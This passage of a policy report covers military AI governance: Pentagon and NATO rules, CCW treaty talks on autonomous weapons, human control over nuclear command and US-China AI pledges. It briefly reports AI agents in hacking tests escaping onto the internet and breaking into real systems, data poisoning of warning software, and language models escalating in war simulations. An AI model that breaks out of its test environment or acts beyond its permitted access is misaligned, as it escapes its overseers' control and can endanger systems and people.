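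On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Annual review suits a technology that changes this fast. But the memorandum's purpose is to accelerate military AI, so a revision could loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise them, step in and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.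 The office that would test whether the systems work in realistic conditions would struggle to do so under a proposed two-thirds cut to its budget.

### NATO, the Political Declaration and REAIM

The international commitments cover more kinds of software than Directive 3000.09 but have much less force. NATO's members adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. *Governability* includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to decision-support software as well as weapons, so they are directly relevant to NATO's own version of Maven, which it acquired in 2025 (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). But each member decides what the principles require in practice.

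The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more concrete. The more than 50 states that endorsed it say they should, among other things, conduct legal reviews, give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, train its users to understand its limits, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications. These steps are close to the review described above, and the declaration covers decision support. Leaving Maven-like software unreviewed would be hard to reconcile with the declaration, but no other state could take an endorsing state to court for doing so.

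REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its first call to action. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In September 2025, an expert commission set up by the Dutch government published *Responsible by Design*, which argues that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start instead of leaving them to a final check. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the resulting principles, which cover human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing, training and sharing information about national oversight. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

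| Instrument | Force | Covers targeting software? | Most useful requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binding on treaty parties | Disputed | Legal review before use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | Mostly no | Senior approval and realistic tests |
| NATO principles | Political | Yes | Ability to trace and switch off |
| Political Declaration | Political | Yes | Defined uses, lifelong testing |
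| REAIM 2026 outcome | Political | Yes | Sharing how national oversight works |

States may have left REAIM partly because its texts became more demanding, but even the 2026 text was non-binding, and relations between Washington and its European allies were poor by then. Support for the principles extends beyond the states that signed, since the Pentagon's own directive already requires testing and training. States are far less willing to let anyone else see the test results.

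### When AI could reduce civilian harm

Militaries killed civilians by mistake long before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can process far more video than any group of analysts. It could warn a pilot that people have just walked into a target area. It could also compare old and new satellite images of every site on a target list, a check that might have saved the school in Minab.

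Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis also warns that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can lead militaries to repeat, faster, the false assumptions behind many past mistakes.

Armies also have to put some of the time they save into checking targets. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as was possible before Maven. If an army strikes ten times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Faster strikes might still save lives overall if they ended a war sooner, but the fighting in Iran was still going on almost nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes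 with victory.

The last condition is that someone checks the results afterwards. In February 2024, US air strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A US official had said publicly that AI helped find the targets, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian death. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes it as the first that any military has acknowledged from AI-assisted strikes. But when asked whether AI had been involved, US Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the military can't compare them with strikes that didn't, so it can't find out whether the software reduces or increases civilian deaths.

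## Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

A government that reviews its own weapons in private decides for itself how strict to be. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss common rules for autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a similar protocol.

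### What a treaty would contain

A CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, before delegations cut it back in their final session. It has four main parts:

- The *characterisation* describes the weapon. Diplomats prefer this word to "definition" because it leaves room for later changes.
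- The *prohibitions* cover weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. They also forbid any use whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.
- The *restrictions* apply to all other autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and should stop it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement.
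- The *accountability* rules keep states and individuals responsible for what the weapon does, and require states to investigate possible violations.

The combination of prohibitions and restrictions is called the two-tier proposal. It would apply, for example, to a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The proposal would ban the weapon if its software attacks anyone who moves, whether soldier or civilian. If the software reliably recognises air-defence radars, an army could use the weapon, but should limit where and how long it searches, for example to one valley for one hour. A missile-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would also be legal, within a defined perimeter and with a way to switch it off.

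Using a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already illegal, so the ban adds less than it seems to. It most clearly adds a duty not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer such weapons, apart from a few for training and developing countermeasures. The restrictions could change more, since no treaty specifies how long or how widely an autonomous weapon may search. But the draft introduces them with "should", so they might not bind anyone even if the text became a protocol.

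The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants stricter rules. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A school occupied by soldiers can be a lawful target, but only because of how they are using it, so a person, not the weapon, would have to select it. The radar-hunting drone would stay legal, but the same drone programmed to hunt infantry would not, however well it recognised soldiers. This rule is easier to apply than one that depends on predicting whether a weapon can comply with the law, but armies would have to give up some weapons they might have used lawfully, for instance against troops in an empty desert.

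### How the wording changes what is covered

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) leaves out the identification step, describing such weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets" without human intervention.

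The extra verb matters because it gives a government another way to argue that a weapon isn't covered. Suppose an operator marks a column of trucks on a screen, and a loitering munition then picks one truck and hits it. The government could argue that the munition falls outside the draft's wording because a human identified the target. The ICRC's wording would cover it because the munition made the selection. The draft partly closes this gap with a note that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, for example by telling it to look for trucks.

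Taken literally, the word "lethal" could exclude a weapon built to destroy missiles or radars rather than people. Another note in the draft guards against this by keeping a system within the characterisation even if it can be used without causing deaths. This is sensible because weapons aimed at objects also kill people, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

| System and use | "Identify, select, and engage" | "Select and apply force" | Draft with "lethal" read literally |
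|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, person approves the exact target | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Loitering munition, person marks a column and drone picks a truck | Disputed | Covered | Disputed |
| Loitering munition, searches for radars alone | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Missile defence, person approves each launch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
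| Missile defence, automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

A third note allows states to later exclude some types of system, and missile defence is an obvious candidate. Neither wording covers targeting software such as Maven if an officer approves each strike.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned in September 2025 that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the talks "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus. A year later the group agreed on a characterisation. The United States praised it as flexible and clear, while Italy thought it broad enough to refine in later negotiations. Italy's view suggests that states have postponed some of the argument.

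### Whether the law already requires human control

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully. "Is needed" can mean that the law already requires human control, or only that such control is a practical way to follow other rules.

The difference would matter if a commander launched a loitering munition over a wide area for six hours, with nobody watching and no way to recall it. Suppose it destroys an enemy radar and harms no civilians. If human control is a legal requirement in its own right, the commander has probably broken the law. If control is only a means of complying with the law, the commander has done nothing illegal unless they took too little care to protect civilians when launching the munition.

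Those who think the law already requires human control can point out that humanitarian law places its duties on states and people, not machines. A person must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, which requires knowing roughly what the weapon will hit and when. This is a strong argument for some human control, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether a person must approve each attack. Türkiye took the opposite position in September 2026, when it maintained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

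The term "context-appropriate" is meant to cover both weapons above. A crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate over each shot, but it can decide beforehand when to switch the system on and which airspace to defend. A drone that searches near a town for an hour leaves a person much more time to check. But unless the term is defined in more detail, a government could call almost any level of control appropriate.

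States disagree even about where the word "human" belongs. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". American and Turkish diplomats afterwards said the adopted text referred to "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control has to be human. France and Italy still understood the text to mean human control.

### The case that existing law is enough

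Russia told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing reason for new bans or limits. It also argued that autonomy could reduce the harm weapons do, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. India warned against stigmatising new technology and creating a parallel set of rules.

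Serious arguments support this position. New software could make a treaty's definition of autonomous weapons obsolete, but not the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which applies no matter what chooses the target. A ban could also outlaw a weapon that would have hurt fewer civilians than the artillery an army would use instead. And many of the worst attacks on civilians break existing rules, so a government willing to ignore those may ignore new ones too.

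The argument is weaker on the details. Existing law requires "feasible" precautions, but two careful military lawyers could disagree on whether that permits a six-hour search over farmland. Austria told the meeting that leaving such questions to each country would produce a "myriad" of national interpretations. The United States itself asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law is already clear enough. Clarifying the law wouldn't require a treaty, since states could also do it in a non-binding document, as the United States preferred.

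A treaty would do the most good if it settled these practical questions. If it only restated that armies must obey humanitarian law, Russia would be right that a new treaty is unnecessary.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and deleted important paragraphs. France listed omissions, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and practical ways to apply accountability. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

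The CCW's Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, was then to decide what the group should do with its elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

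Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over observers' rights that disrupted the first day of the conference, when Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) follows the text through the closed-door talks. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the account of the wording is unusually precise.

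| Stage | Task | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2021 | "elaborate" | possible measures |
| Mandate of 2023 | "consider and formulate" | elements of an instrument |
| Proposal of October 2026 | "negotiate" | a binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | "negotiate" | a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate" | an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
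| Final version, Saturday | "elaborate" | an instrument |

By Thursday evening, delegations had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The "framework protocol" puzzled people, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. At one point, the majority offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would become a protocol, but the presumption soon disappeared. At about two in the morning, Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, the text no longer contained either phrase.

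The United States was less visible at the end, but it had helped weaken the text earlier. According to Jurist, it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. China's position was less clear. In September it had supported the "continuous development of rules" and a next mandate that everyone could accept, without committing to a protocol.

The final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to produce an instrument. Only afterwards will states decide, also by consensus, whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was gloomier, saying that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the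 lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The new verb, "elaborate", matters less than the lack of a commitment to a protocol. Diplomats often use "elaborate" for treaties. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's new mandate specifies only "an instrument", which could turn out to be a list of good practices. It is still a small advance on 2023, when the group's task was to write only elements of an instrument.

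### The General Assembly votes

A large majority of states support action at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's 2025 resolution had received 156 votes. The full Assembly's vote in December 2025 drew 164, but attendance differs between the two bodies, so the one-vote difference does not indicate a loss of support.

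Voting for a resolution is also easier than accepting a treaty, so a vote for the resolution is not necessarily a promise to join one. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. That is a majority of the UN's members, but far fewer than the 163 that voted for the resolution.

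The Assembly deals with military AI more broadly in separate resolutions, which also cover the decision-support systems that the CCW text leaves out. The first, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A follow-up resolution in 2025 led to an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Such exchanges can help governments compare their practices but cannot adopt rules. Governments therefore have a much weaker forum for negotiating rules on software that proposes targets than on weapons that choose targets themselves, although armies already use such software on a far larger scale.

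### Three ways forward

**Staying in the CCW** keeps the major military powers in the talks. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea warned that separate efforts would fragment the rules. A protocol that Russia, China and the United States accepted would be worth more than a stricter one that they ignored. But consensus lets the states with the most to lose from limits block them. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. That could allow negotiations to start despite objections, but adopting the protocol would still in practice require consensus.

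**The General Assembly** could start negotiations by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, and the Assembly adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. Governments can still refuse to join a treaty adopted this way. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed and the United States never ratified.

Willing states would write **a separate treaty**, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996, after CCW talks had produced only modest limits on landmines, Canada invited other governments to agree on a complete ban within about a year, and 122 states signed one in December 1997. Norway started a similar process after CCW states failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 107 states adopted a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India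 stayed out of both treaties.

The bans still had a large effect. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Stigma can also influence countries outside a treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016. But the war in Ukraine has shown the limits of this approach. Both sides have used cluster munitions, and the United States supplied Ukraine with some from its stocks. A ban is hardest to keep for countries that border a major power outside it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

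Autonomous weapons are a more difficult case than either precedent. Many armies had acceptable substitutes for landmines, but they expect autonomy to become central to how they fight, especially when an enemy jams the link between a drone and its pilot. Autonomous weapons are also harder for an inspector to recognise than landmines, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a software setting. A separate treaty would therefore restrain its members' purchases and exports more than it would change how Russia or the United States fights.

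The most promising course is probably to keep negotiating in the CCW for its two years while preparing to move to the General Assembly in 2028. Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", and India and the United States also want the work to stay in the CCW. A credible plan to move would give these governments a reason to compromise. If they still refuse, the majority would at least have a finished text, and could add the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is clearer than anything the CCW has agreed.

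## Keeping nuclear decisions human and handling crises between states

The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so its talks leave out the decision to use nuclear weapons, the military decision in which a mistake would do the most damage. Each of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has a system of sensors, computers, communication links and procedures through which its leaders would learn of an attack and order a response. Specialists call this system *nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3.

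### Where AI can enter nuclear command

RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, lists the main functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and carrying out commands. Early-warning computers have followed fixed rules for decades. The new concern is software that learns from large amounts of data. A government could use such software at any step between the first sensor reading and a launch.

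| Step | Possible use of AI | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Spotting missile launches in satellite and radar data | A harmless event looks like a launch |
| Analysis | Combining reports to judge what an adversary intends | An exercise looks like preparation for war |
| Planning | Proposing targets and responses | Slower or milder options never reach the leader |
| Communication | Routing messages and detecting intruders | A genuine message arrives late or altered |
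| Launch authority | Giving or carrying out the order | A launch happens without anyone deciding on it |

A pledge of human control over launch covers only the last row. Leaders already have a strong reason to keep that control, since few want a machine to start a nuclear war on their behalf. The closest anyone is known to have come to giving it up is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, even it needed a human crew.

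The earlier steps determine what the leader believes when making the decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

Some invented numbers show why the radar mattered. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The satellite system would certainly detect an attack, but it also gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. When it sounds an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

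0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose a radar with the same error rate also reports missiles. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, both will be wrong together on only one day in a million, and the chance of a real attack rises to about 50%. But if AI software merges the two feeds and a single flaw makes both appear to show missiles, the second report adds no evidence, and the chance is still 0.1%. A president who saw two sources agreeing on the screen would still have complete control over whether to launch, but would be badly mistaken about the facts.

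A crisis makes this worse. If leaders already think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that day, a single alarm is enough to raise that chance to 50%. They also have little time, because a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, and detecting and assessing it uses much of that.

RSIS adds that developers have little realistic data for training or testing such systems, so good results in simulations may not carry over to real operations. An adversary could also tamper with the training data to make the software ignore a particular threat, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis. At the planning step, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate,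 and in rare cases a model chose to use nuclear weapons. The models are now old and no government had trained them for the job, so the study is better evidence that advice from language models needs testing than of how a current system would behave.

AI could still have a role in early warning. Better software might have recognised that sunlight caused the false alarm in 1983. But a government that uses AI for this should keep at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the same software, and make sure its officers can see which source is which.

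### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly first addressed the subject on 1 December 2025, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Although it is not legally binding, the resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, so it covers every row of the table. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other states voluntarily how they implement those policies.

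The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

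According to RSIS, France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. The objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. But it is a weak reason to vote against human control, which all three say they already maintain. In 2022 they jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that promise to warning and analysis, so on paper they had already accepted much of what the resolution calls for.

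Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but it only abstained. Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow because it left out risks outside command systems. One such risk is that AI could help a state find its enemy's hidden missiles, which might tempt it to strike first. Pakistan also complained that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose.

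Klare (2025) explains in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the better-known American complaint, about "centralized control over a critical technology", concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. RSIS suspects the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. This is plausible because their stated objections are mostly about the forum and the drafting, and none of them defended automated launch.

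### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was narrower than the 2022 promise because it left out the steps that inform the decision, but it was the first such statement to include China.

The next commitments came out of trade talks in September 2026. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the same round of talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

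Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own account. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next session "in November 2026", and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Both governments announced faster work on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the Chinese statement gave few details.

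The White House and Chinese accounts of the AI measures are nearly the same. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as placing the next session "by" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese account uses "AI" throughout. The difference in names matters because, as Berkowitz points out, the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

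The channel seems to have remained a plan. A week after the summit, the United States was still going to propose it, judging by the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. On 10 November Bessent described it as planned and said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

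Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them.

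| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, November 2024 | Human control over the decision | Same | Affirmation by both leaders |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Next session "by" November | Next session "in" November | Separate written statements |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed to establish it | Same | Separate written statements, no published procedures |
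| Military crisis communication, September 2026 | Faster work | Memorandum "as soon as possible" | Promise to write a document |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans involved; no autonomy for "major" actions | AI should stay under human control | Bessent's interview; nothing on military use in China's account |

The Shenzhen understanding is the broadest of these commitments and has the weakest written basis. Xinhua's account is short and may be incomplete, so what it omits doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. But Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails without defining them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

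Bessent's wording is also hard to apply. If humans must take part in "any" military decision that uses AI, the rule is stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons. It might also rule out missile defences that fire automatically. If the rule covers only "major" actions, someone has to decide whether a drone strike on one radar is major. Requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring them to be in control, because an officer who clicks "approve" every 20 seconds would count as involved.

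It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still due on 17 November, and that public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a session. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their conversation can't replace a working meeting to settle who will staff the channel.

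### How two navies learned to avoid incidents

A *confidence-building measure* is an arrangement that makes each side's conduct easier for the other to predict or interpret, without reducing either side's forces. The most famous example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but a 1972 agreement between their navies is a better model because it covers what to do before and after an incident as well as during one.

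In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, sometimes pointing guns at each other or cutting across each other's bows. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Each captain had to guess whether the other was showing off, steering badly or about to attack.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed this in several practical steps:

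- It named dangerous conduct. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side.
- It required ships to use agreed signals to show what they were doing.
- It required advance warning, normally three to five days, of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft.
- It had the navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés, and meet every year to review what had happened.

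Although the agreement had no inspectors or penalties, dangerous encounters became much less common. They did not stop entirely, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The annual meetings were probably as important as the rules, because naval officers could discuss a near miss professionally before it became a diplomatic problem. These meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

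### The same steps in an AI false alarm

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability, and a mistake leaves the agent connected to the internet. Several companies' models broke into real systems this way in 2026. In this case, the agent enters a Chinese network that carries data from missile-warning radars, and data from some of the radars stops arriving. An attacker would want to disable the radars before launching missiles, so Chinese commanders have good reason to suspect that missiles will follow.

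Under an agreement like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, governments would name the dangerous conduct in advance. Sending an AI agent into the other side's nuclear command network would be the equivalent of aiming a gun at its ships. Intelligence agencies would dislike a ban on this because they want to know what happens in those networks, but they could still accept a narrower rule requiring a person to direct any such operation.

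If the United States announced its missile tests and large exercises in advance, Chinese commanders could rule out other explanations more easily and would be less likely to connect the silent radars with an unexplained launch. Such notice doesn't need a new treaty. China gave the United States some notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

Next, the American duty officer should use the incident channel to send China information it can check, such as the internet addresses the agent is using and the time the test began. Chinese engineers could then block those addresses and see whether the radars recover. A denial alone would be worth little, since an attacker would send the same message. The American officer would need the authority to send the information within minutes, and the Chinese officer would need a direct line to the commanders watching the radars.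 A channel run by trade negotiators would probably be too slow, so the military memorandum matters even though it may not mention AI.

After an incident, both sides would review it and add any dangerous conduct they had missed to the list. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. The naval agreement supports this argument, because officers who meet every year know whom to call and have some idea of whom to believe.

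The plan could fail at several points. The United States can't warn China about a loose agent it doesn't know about, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A company would have to detect the problem and tell the government before anyone could use the channel. The United States might also hesitate to share details that reveal how the agent got in. And China might not answer. If either side closes the channel to show displeasure, it will be unavailable when relations are worst. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The year before, Beijing had cancelled several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

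### Whether unverified pledges help

Outsiders cannot inspect a government's nuclear command software, and governments are unlikely to let them. The pledges so far to keep nuclear decisions in human hands therefore depend on trust or self-interest.

The case for such pledges is strongest for nuclear launch. Neither president gains from giving up control over nuclear weapons, so the pledge commits each side to what it already wants to do and reassures it that the other isn't preparing something reckless. It also helps officials argue against automated retaliation at home, because a Chinese or American planner who proposed it would have to explain why the president should break a public promise.

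The argument against such a pledge is that it would change very little, because both sides would have kept control anyway. It may also do some harm if leaders treat the problem as solved and do nothing about the warning software. The naval agreement is weaker support for unverified promises than it appears, because each captain could see whether the other ship was aiming its guns, while a breach of an AI pledge might be a few lines of code that the other side could not see. Even an honest government could gradually breach the pledge if its officers came to approve whatever the software recommended.

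On balance, the 2024 pledge is worth having because both sides have their own reasons to keep it, but it doesn't cover the most likely mistakes. The Shenzhen understanding is too vague to reassure a commander in a crisis, and if the two governments interpret it differently, each could later accuse the other of cheating. They could improve it without inspections by publishing one text in both languages, extending it to warning and analysis as France, the United Kingdom and the United States did in 2022, and regularly testing the incident channel with a harmless message. A test call is easy to verify, unlike a pledge about software, because the caller can tell whether anyone answered. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

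## Agreeing limits on AI development and verifying them

The promises between Washington and Beijing concern how people use AI and do not limit how capable the next models may become. Such a limit would require much more trust, because a government that secretly broke it might gain a lasting advantage over one that kept it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

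### Treaties and laws that would slow or stop development

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find a reason to stop it. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

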